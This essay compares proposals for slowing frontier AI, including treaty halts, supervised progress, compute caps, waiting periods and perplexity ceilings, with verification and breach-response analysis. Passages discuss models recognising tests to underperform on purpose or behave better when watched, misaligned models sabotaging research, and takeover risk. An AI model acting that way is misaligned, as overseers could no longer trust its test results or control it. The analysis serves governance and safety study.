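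AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further by proposing that American and Chinese inspectors work inside frontier companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Under the proposal, they could look at the jobs that use the most compute and check whether AI is doing research by itself. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can verify limits on research at a known company. It doesn't help with an undeclared laboratory, and each government would have to let its rival's officials read its leading companies' secrets.

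Monitoring researchers also becomes less effective as AI replaces them. A covert project in 2025 needed skilled researchers, any of whom might have revealed it. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI already does much of the research work there, so a later covert project could manage with fewer people.

Even so, a leaky ban could be worth having. Most researchers want to publish and to hold legal jobs, so a ban would stop much of the work even without inspections. If it cut the yearly gain in software efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the time until 16 chips could match GPT-6 Astra's training in a one-year run would rise from about 8 years to about 21.

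Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but warned that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective. They were already concerned about models that improve by using more compute for inference, because the agreement's limits apply to training.

In August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much. If models could do that, they wrote, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's evidence suggests that the best models are now that capable. A halt adopted today would therefore have to restrict some uses of existing models, but the draft has little detail on how inspectors would tell AI research from other work.

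The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues also expect that it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, putting sensitive information at risk, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable.

### Plan A: slow progress under joint supervision

Plan A, which Larsen calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, would let capabilities keep rising under supervision. The United States and China would set a common ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. Each country would regulate its own companies and could check on the other's. Developers would publish how they train their models, but customers' conversations would be mostly private. According to Astral Codex Ten, other countries would accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share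 of the wealth, but they would have only a limited say in decisions.

The two designs differ most on whether advanced AI should help with alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI's agreement would halt AI development before AI could automate AI research, because early systems might be misaligned themselves or unable to solve alignment. Plan A would pause development when AI reached about the level of the best human experts, keep the AI in guarded data centres and use it to work on alignment. If that failed, the pause could continue indefinitely.

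Kokotajlo says in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a decade of research by people alone probably wouldn't solve alignment, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people might solve it in a few years. Both positions rest on guesses about how hard alignment is. The better argument for Plan A is that agreements don't last. Astral Codex Ten notes that the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons held for a few decades and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A halt that had to last half a century might collapse before anyone had made superintelligence safe.

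Verification spending would be a small part of Plan A's burden. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Social disruption would be a much larger part. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments would support people with a dividend from the AI economy.

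The plan's designers see a 5% to 20% chance that it or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these guesses give a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids a total catastrophe. Kokotajlo defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse.

The scenario's timetable is already out of date by the team's own forecasts. In it, the two governments agree in 2029, a year before AI would otherwise have fully automated AI research. In November 2026, the forecasters moved the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, so a deal in 2029 would come about two years too late unless developers had slowed down in the meantime.

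For this reason, the United States might have to act first. Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to do the same, since Chinese progress builds largely on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends moving from national to international limits as early as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Negotiators would have about that long to reach an agreement, or longer if the United States slowed down instead of pausing.

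### Who decides, and who gains

Plan A says far more about how the two countries would watch and deter each other than about how they would settle a disagreement. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a critic points to an episode in the scenario's 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. The critic argues that international agreements are supposed to replace this kind of contest with a dispute procedure like the World Trade Organization's, and that without one, neither government would sign a deal that put its economy at a rival's mercy.

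The AI Futures Project replies that its team debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It argues that open research, a credible threat and case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials planned together every day despite distrusting one another.

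The comparison shows that rivals can cooperate closely, but the wartime allies had a common enemy whose actions they could both see. Under Plan A, the two countries would be arguing about whether a danger existed. A default rule would remove much of the problem. MIRI's draft has one for medium-sized training runs, which don't start if either country's inspector withholds approval. Plan A could apply the same rule to new methods, so that neither country uses one until both accept it. Either side could abuse such a veto to hold back the other's companies, so the rule would need a time limit or an independent technical review.

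Commentators also disagree about why China would sign. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the AI race, so a treaty that enforced a tie would suit it. The critic in the discussion doubts that Chinese leaders see it that way. The American lead in AI models is perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. The AI Futures Project answers that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

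Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* identifies a deeper difficulty. Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. But a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, shows how large the concession is. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute and China has 8%. By 2040 they have 35% and 20%, and other countries have the rest. If the agreement then collapsed into a race, China would start from a much stronger position.

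Friedman's objection is weakest when neither side is confident of winning. An American government that expected to lose its lead anyway would give up less by sharing it. Plan A is therefore more plausible if China keeps closing the gap than if the United States pulls away.

The critic also objects to surveillance. Inspectors could gain access to nearly everything that passes through an AI, when people and businesses use AI for almost all important decisions. The plan promises that some services won't store what customers write, but guarantees this fully for only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. The AI Futures Project says the plan would still work with far more private computing and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. The group also thinks surveillance would be worse in a race. That may be true, but the two governments could easily agree to drop the privacy rules, since neither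 relies on them to restrain the other.

### Notification, shared testing and incident reports

Governments could agree to exchange information without limiting anything. Scher and colleagues give the fullest outline of this in the opening stages of a hypothetical path towards their own agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They would set up secure links between senior officials and start research on verification.

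The two governments would then exchange confidential reports every year on their most consequential AI systems. Each report would describe a system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the location and size of the data centres, but would leave out model weights and algorithms. The governments would also notify each other before major training runs and releases. Other countries could join later by filling in the same forms.

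Shared testing could use the method in the full agreement, in which officials of the technical body test models at monitored sites. Other states may see a summary of the results but don't receive the model. Scher and colleagues also suggest common standards for testing whether open-weight models could help someone build a biological weapon. Both governments have an interest in such standards, whichever is ahead, because a terrorist could use a model from either country.

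Such a regime is the easiest to agree on, and the incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 is a start. But this kind of regime is also the easiest to evade, because a developer can report only what it notices. The delay over Anthropic's false police tip showed this problem.

A light regime wouldn't slow development, but it would help governments respond faster later, as the Vienna Convention did for ozone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* advises against smaller first steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. This objection is strong if governments treat notification as a substitute for limits, but much weaker if they draft the limits at the same time and leave them ready to sign.

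### Relying on a national lead

A government could also decline any treaty and try to stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* outlines an American version of this strategy, which is to keep the advantage in compute for as long as possible, protect technical secrets from Chinese spies and compete hard on applications. This requires neither a rival's consent nor foreign inspectors, and the government doesn't have to share its lead as it would under a treaty.

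Supporters of this approach hope that the leading country would use its lead to be careful. A country a year ahead could in principle spend most of that year on safety and still finish first. Whether this works depends on the length of the lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months and the critic of Plan A at eight. Astral Codex Ten considers leads of one or two years. Kokotajlo thinks that making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. If he is right, only the longest of these leads could be enough.

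A fast takeoff makes the choice harder. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a country that entered the takeoff six months before its rival could make five years' worth of progress at the old pace in that time. It could use those six months to pull ahead or to make its systems safe, but it would struggle to do both. Larsen doubts that the winner of a race would have much of a lead or would choose to slow down. A rival could also erase the lead overnight by stealing the leader's model weights.

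Even a successful lead would be dangerous, because a company or government with the only superintelligence could dominate its own country as well as its rivals. Relying on a lead is most reasonable if alignment is easy, or if AI capabilities level off before anyone gains decisive power. The approach fails sooner if training a dangerous AI takes little compute, because the leader would have to stay ahead of many groups instead of one.

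### Four cases

Suppose that governments receive a clear warning, and that the leading developers would reach a dangerous capability either nine months or three years later. Suppose also that the training needs either 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year, which would be hard to hide, or 1,000, which would fit in an ordinary-looking building. These are the other inputs:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
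| Detection when training needs very large compute | 4 months | Assumed |
| Detection when training needs modest compute | 16 months | Assumed |
| Response under a treaty already in force | 3 months | Assumed |
| Time from alarm to a treaty in force | 6 to 12 months | Measured (Chernobyl convention and test ban) |
| The same, with a text ready and talks under way | 3 months | Measured (test ban, from the start of the Moscow talks) |
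| Registering and moving chips under MIRI's agreement | 4 months | Deadline in the draft, never tried |
| Building Plan A's verification technology | 12 to 24 months | Designers' estimate |

The detection times are how long inspectors would need for a 91% chance of finding a cheat, the chance that deterrence required in the earlier high-ceiling example. Six methods that each have a 10% chance of success every month would reach 91% in about four months, as in Gan's example. To find a small hidden site, inspectors would have to depend on intelligence, informants and interviews. If each of these had a 5% chance of success every month, inspectors would need about 16 months.

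If a treaty is in force when the warning comes, the timing condition gives these results:

| Time to dangerous capability | Compute needed | Detection + response | Margin | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Very large | 4 + 3 = 7 months | 2 months | Yes, narrowly |
| 9 months | Modest | 16 + 3 = 19 months | −10 months | No |
| 36 months | Very large | 4 + 3 = 7 months | 29 months | Yes |
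| 36 months | Modest | 16 + 3 = 19 months | 17 months | Yes, at first |

The calculation assumes that a cheater would move as fast as the leading company. A covert project would usually have much less compute and take longer, so the calculation probably underestimates the margins for very large training runs. The two-month margin could also grow if the parties agreed on a trigger in advance and cut their response time from three months to about five weeks. But a faster response would not be enough in the case with nine months and modest compute, because detection alone takes too long.

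The "yes" for three years and modest compute is temporary. If software efficiency triples every year, a run that needs 1,000 chips today will need 16 in less than four years, and MIRI's rule would not require a cluster of that size to be registered. That date could come later under a halt with a research ban, or sooner under Plan A because of its open research.

Governments would have less time if they started negotiating only after the warning. The next table shows whether the months left after setting up each design would be enough for detection and response.

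| Design | 9 months, very large compute | 9 months, modest compute | 3 years, very large compute | 3 years, modest compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt, negotiated after the warning | No | No | Yes | Yes, with 1 to 7 months to spare |
| Plan A, negotiated after the warning | No | No | Only if set-up takes 29 months or less | No |
| Notification already in place, with a halt ready to sign | No | No | Yes | Yes, with 10 months to spare |
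| Six-month national lead | Only if six months of safety work is enough | Even less likely, with many possible rivals | Only if six months of safety work is enough | Even less likely, with many possible rivals |

With nine months' warning, even governments that had a treaty text ready would spend seven months signing the halt and registering chips. That would leave them two months to catch a cheat, which would take seven. In the nine-month cases, a treaty can therefore work only if it is already in force and dangerous training needs very large compute.

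After a warning, Plan A does worse than the halt because its monitoring technology takes longer to build. Governments could start with a halt on large training runs, which inspectors can verify with existing methods, and then move to Plan A's supervised progress once the monitoring equipment was ready. They would need to agree at the outset on the conditions for restarting, or the country that was behind might prefer to keep the halt.

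### The same case with a low ceiling

The hardest case, with nine months and modest compute, is easier to handle if capabilities level off early. In the earlier example, a low ceiling reduced the chance of detection needed for deterrence from 91% to 33%. The same three methods would reach 33% in just under three months. Detection and a three-month response would then take about six months in total, so a treaty already in force would pass the test with about three months to spare.

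| Nine months, modest compute | High ceiling | Low ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed to deter cheating | 91% | 33% |
| Time to reach it | 16 months | 3 months |
| Response | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | 19 months | 6 months |
| In time? | No | Yes |

Every number in this comparison is assumed. The 33% and 91% depend on invented values for what a cheater gains and loses, but the direction of the change does not.

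A low ceiling also weakens the case for a strict treaty. MIRI's halt would sacrifice a great deal to stop a rival from gaining a modest lead, when notification and shared testing might be enough. These measures would still have to cover dangers that don't require superintelligence, such as models that can break into well-defended networks. Governments won't know the ceiling when they choose a treaty, so a light one is a safe choice only if they can tighten it before capabilities rise much further.

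## Limiting the speed or the height directly

Governments can try to limit how fast and how far AI capabilities rise even if they can't predict either. People in AI policy call this pacing, which means slowing development to a chosen rate without stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, published on 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. Dean and Larsen had published one of the most concrete proposals so far the day before.

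### Capping the compute spent on better AI

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to disclose how they use their chips, and then to shift chips away from making models more capable. A company would start by logging every job. For a research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it would record which model answered and whether the company later trained on the result.

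The company would then convert all its chip time into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities work. An independent auditor would check the figures. Finally, a cap would limit the share that goes to capabilities. Dean and Larsen give an example of a company's disclosure before and after such a shift:

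| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, mainly on safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities compute, which falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to put a longer-lasting agreement in place, such as Plan A or MIRI's halt.

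Two factors may explain why such a deep cut adds only about a year. First, going from 66% to 15% reduces the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4, but by Forethought's equations, software progress would slow by a factor of only about 2.4, because a smaller number of AI researchers would duplicate less of one another's work. Second, the cap limits the share of the company's chips, and the company keeps buying more. If its stock grew 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, 15% of it would provide as much compute after 15 months as 66% does today.

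Developers can also give safety research more compute without slowing capabilities at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take compute for safety either from customers or from capability research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on reduces that chance to 51% in the model. The best rule he tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every capability and limits how much service customers can lose. It therefore excludes the long slowdowns that Dean and Larsen hope for, so it doesn't show that they would be useless.

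### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen count any job that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. Experiments on algorithms, work on training data and the training of stronger models clearly qualify. Other cases are harder to classify, such as a tool that shows why a model makes mistakes, which could help a developer fix dangerous behaviour or improve the model's mathematics. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition, but argue that the exact boundary matters little if companies can't get large capability gains from permitted jobs.

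This leaves auditors with a lot to judge. Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap that constrained a company would give it strong reasons to cheat. The company could mislabel jobs or use compute outside its own records. Executives could lie, or staff could cheat without telling them. Dean and Larsen would therefore move the disclosures into documents that carry legal liability, such as financial reports, as soon as possible.

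They argue that extra auditing measures could reduce the error to as little as about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than the cap allows. The cap would still slow it down, since 21% is far below 66%.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a way to avoid most of the classification. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, including the code. A company that secretly used the 25% to improve its models would pay for the work and give its rivals the results. Auditors would mostly need to check that the company had published everything. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant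 to their real systems. The group would start the research requirement at about 5% and raise it if the research proved useful for safety without advancing capabilities too much.

### Waiting periods

A government could also make companies wait before they use a new model to build the next one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for any model significantly more capable than earlier ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time.

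A waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement, which Ord's argument about generation times shows would rule out infinite growth. If building and testing a model takes *b* days and the wait is *w* days, then:

*rounds per year = 365 ÷ (b + w)*

| Time to build and test a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
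| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Almost none | No limit | 26 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

If a new model takes three months to build, a 14-day wait between models reduces the number built in a given period by about a seventh. If AI shortened the work to a week, the same wait would reduce the number by two thirds. Waiting periods therefore have the greatest effect in a fast takeoff. The AI Futures Project notes that people who doubt a fast takeoff will happen might accept them because they would expect to lose little.

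The table overstates the delay, though, because during each wait researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) criticizes the 14-day commitment, supposing that dangerous AI is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and six 60-day waits to almost a year. But in a simulation in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

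Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gets similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. If it applied only to large ones, a company could avoid it by making many small updates.

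In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, the waiting period he later proposed would provide less than half a year. The AI Futures Project had suggested a lag of about nine months.

Besides adding delay, even a short wait would lead companies to release some models to the public before using them for their own research. Outsiders would then see what those models can do before the models have shaped their successors. The wait would also postpone the point at which a model with the wrong goals could sabotage that research.

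Postponing a training run does much less. Lifland calculates that delaying a pre-training run by six weeks would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The setback is small because researchers keep finding better methods while training is on hold, then use them all at once when it resumes. Lifland (2026) calls this a software overhang in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Another country could also steal these methods during the delay.

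A compute cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag matters more later, when models improve faster. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say they would ideally combine the two. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December, would impose both. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. During the lag, a developer could train and test a new model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

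### A ceiling measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposals would limit height instead. On 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become. Companies would need safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already suggested a measure for such limits.

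In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To measure how well it predicts, a developer gives it a text it has never seen and records the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and perplexity is another way to express it:

*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N*

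*perplexity = e^loss*

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

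| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Models begin to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Companies would promise not to cross a first limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, and would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the method in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

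A limit on perplexity, unlike a limit on FLOP, takes better algorithms into account. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a better measure than compute alone, though perhaps not exactly the right one for pacing.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published the company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage when the model learns much of how to write code and solve scientific problems.

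凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his main evidence. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If this is the index that METR tracked, the difference equals about a year of progress at the pace before the recent acceleration. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

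Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. If companies could go no further in pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks in which models practise) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's models support his first point.

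Companies' figures also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token lower. If two models predict a text equally well but the second splits it into 30% more tokens, a loss per token of 0.78 for the first corresponds to 0.60 for the second. Measuring loss per character on a common text would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are not hard.

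Loss does not measure the capability a model gains after pre-training, and this gap is much harder to close. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures cover the gap, but most of them depend on tests.

### When models recognise tests

Pachocki expects models to become increasingly aware of when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognises a capability test could perform badly on purpose, and one that recognises a safety test could behave better than it would in real use. Either behaviour would make a limit based on test results less reliable.

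A company could also train a model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors search the company's records for attempts at such training. Both methods require access to the model and to the company's internal work.

Loss is probably less vulnerable to deception by the model, since a developer can calculate it from raw predictions before the training that turns the model into an agent. But companies could raise an OpenAI-style limit only after showing that they could understand and monitor AI behaviour. If models behaved well whenever they noticed a test, companies could appear to meet that requirement without making anything safer. Models' ability to recognise tests is therefore a bigger problem for deciding when to raise a limit than for measuring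 whether a model has reached it. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### What an outsider would have to check

Every limit on a company requires a full inventory of its chips, because the company could otherwise break the rule on hardware that nobody was watching. Lifland argues that this applies even to rules that never mention compute. Beyond the inventory, the limits make different demands:

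| Limit | What outsiders must check | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capabilities compute | The purpose of each large job | Label capabilities work as safety research |
| Waiting period | When each model last changed, and which models do AI research | Make many small updates, or use another company's newer model |
| Ceiling on perplexity | The loss of every model, including unreleased ones, on a shared text | Worsen the score, or rely on reinforcement learning |
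| Ceiling on tested capability | The true ability of every finished model | Underperform on tests |

A waiting period looks easiest to check, because dates are harder to dispute than the purpose of an experiment. But auditors would still have to distinguish AI research from other uses of a model and make sure that staff didn't use the new model through the company's public service. Checking a perplexity ceiling requires the least information about daily work, but a single perplexity score per model doesn't show inspectors how much reinforcement learning has improved the model.

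Some of the proposals don't provide for outside checks. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays name no outside verifier. But Amodei's framework includes evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

### Regulatory capture

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Established companies can afford auditors and lawyers that newcomers can't. They may also welcome a rule that stops rivals from overtaking them. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this before, when it argued for regulation.

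The California bill exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion, which addresses part of the objection. The AI Futures Project adds that a compute cap is harder to abuse than a rule that depends on a judgement of risk. Every frontier company would face the same percentage, so a government would have less room to punish a company it disliked or excuse one it favoured.

An equal percentage still affects companies differently. A company with many paying customers can earn money from the chips it moves out of research, while one with few may have to leave them idle. The company with the most chips would also keep the largest research programme. These are reasons for someone other than the leading companies to choose the limits, and for legislators to look at who gains from each measure, but they don't show that companies would be safer without limits.

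IFP would make pacing conditional. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks, and companies would move resources elsewhere only after crossing a threshold. Companies would give up less if the danger never appeared, but it would again be necessary to prove that one of them had crossed the threshold.

### Losing ground to China

A limit on American companies alone could help Chinese companies catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China, which builds on American models and algorithms, would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. On these figures, a 15% cap would use up roughly the whole year, and a 60-day wait about a third of it.

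In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is its AI compute, about nine times as much as China's. As AI does more of the work, a country's supply of researchers and workers increasingly depends on its compute. If American companies could spend only 15% of their compute on capabilities research while Chinese companies spent 66%, the United States would still have twice as much compute for that research as China. It could use the rest to run AI across its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces.

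But Parrack also considers the case where China pools its compute and the United States can't. Under the same assumptions, if three American companies split the American total equally, each would have about a third less research compute than a single Chinese project. The argument from compute also weakens if export controls fail.

Slowing down could even extend the lead if American companies used the time to protect their models from theft by other states. The AI Futures Project thinks the companies are far from able to prevent such theft now.

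These replies suggest that the American lead allows a short slowdown, but not a long one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try to negotiate an international agreement.

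### From a national limit to an international one

If both countries were bound, a slowdown could last for years or even decades, giving them time to test and improve rules that are too complicated to set up quickly. They could also accept more openness about algorithms, because neither would be the only one giving away its research. But they would first have to agree on auditors, whereas a government acting alone could appoint them for its own companies.

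The auditing would also have to be stricter. An error of 6% might be acceptable for a cap on one company's research, but in a country with ten million declared chips, it would be eight times too large to rule out a single training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

A perplexity limit would need a test text that neither side could train on. Inspectors from both countries could write one after training ended, in Chinese, English and computer code, and run the test together. The countries would still need a separate limit on reinforcement learning, and would have to agree on how much progress in monitoring would justify raising the ceiling.

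The choice of limit also affects who gains. If both countries spent at most 15% of their compute on capabilities, the United States would keep its nine-to-one advantage in research. Under a common ceiling on capabilities, China could catch up to the same level. The United States would therefore have reason to prefer a percentage cap, and China a ceiling.

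## Planning for cheating and collapse

Whichever limit two countries choose, one may break it, or both may eventually abandon it. Negotiators therefore need to agree on how the parties will respond to a suspected breach. They also need to consider how many chips each country will hold when the treaty ends.

### Responses to a suspected breach

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections (visits to suspected sites at short notice). It also allows sanctions, visa bans, export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and, if necessary, disruption of the forbidden project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how disruption could escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning (secretly corrupting a model) to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains.

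The table compares these steps when breakout takes six months, as it would after full automation, and when it takes three years. The one-day deadline for inspections comes from MIRI's draft. The other times are rough judgements.

| Step | Time to start | Time to take effect | Six-month breakout | Three-year breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | 1 day after the order | Days to weeks | Useful, unless the suspect can veto it | Useful |
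| Remote shutdown of declared chips | Hours, if the devices exist | Immediate | Useful | Useful |
| Sanctions | Days | Months to years | Useful mainly as a threat | Useful |
| Cutting off new chips | Days to weeks | Builds up over years | Little effect | Very useful |
| Cyber sabotage | Hours, with access already prepared | Immediate, but hard to predict | Useful for a short delay | Useful for a short delay |
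| Attack on data centres | Days | Immediate | Last resort | Last resort, rarely needed in time |

An inspection is the best first step because it can also clear an innocent state. The parties could get round the veto in MIRI's draft by agreeing that refusing an inspection counts as a breach.

Sanctions take a long time to work, even when they are announced quickly. The UN imposed them on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Iraqi troops were still in Kuwait when a military coalition attacked more than five months later.

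Cutting off new chips is also slow, in this case because the cheater keeps all the chips it already has. If its stock would otherwise have grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, then six months after the cut-off it would still have 55% of the chips it would have had without one. After three years, it would have only 3%. A cut-off works better against a country that imports its chips than against one that can make its own.

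An attack on data centres takes effect at once, but the delay may be short. If factories keep producing chips on trend and the country has somewhere to install them, the time it needs to regain its old stock is:

*years to recover = ln(1 + d) ÷ ln 3.3*

Here *d* is the share of chips destroyed. A country that lost half its chips would recover in four months, and one that lost 90% would recover in six and a half. A country that had split its chips evenly between research and serving customers could lose half of them and continue research at full strength by moving all the surviving chips to research. Destroying chip factories as well would extend the delay to years, but most advanced factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, and the attacker may depend on them too.

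If inspectors take four months to find a project with a breakout time of six months, governments have two months left to respond. That is enough time for an inspection, an ultimatum and a shutdown, but not for sanctions to change the offending government's mind. With a breakout time of three years, the responding governments would have 32 months left, so they could try economic pressure first and keep force in reserve.

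### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states would sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has a reason not to try.

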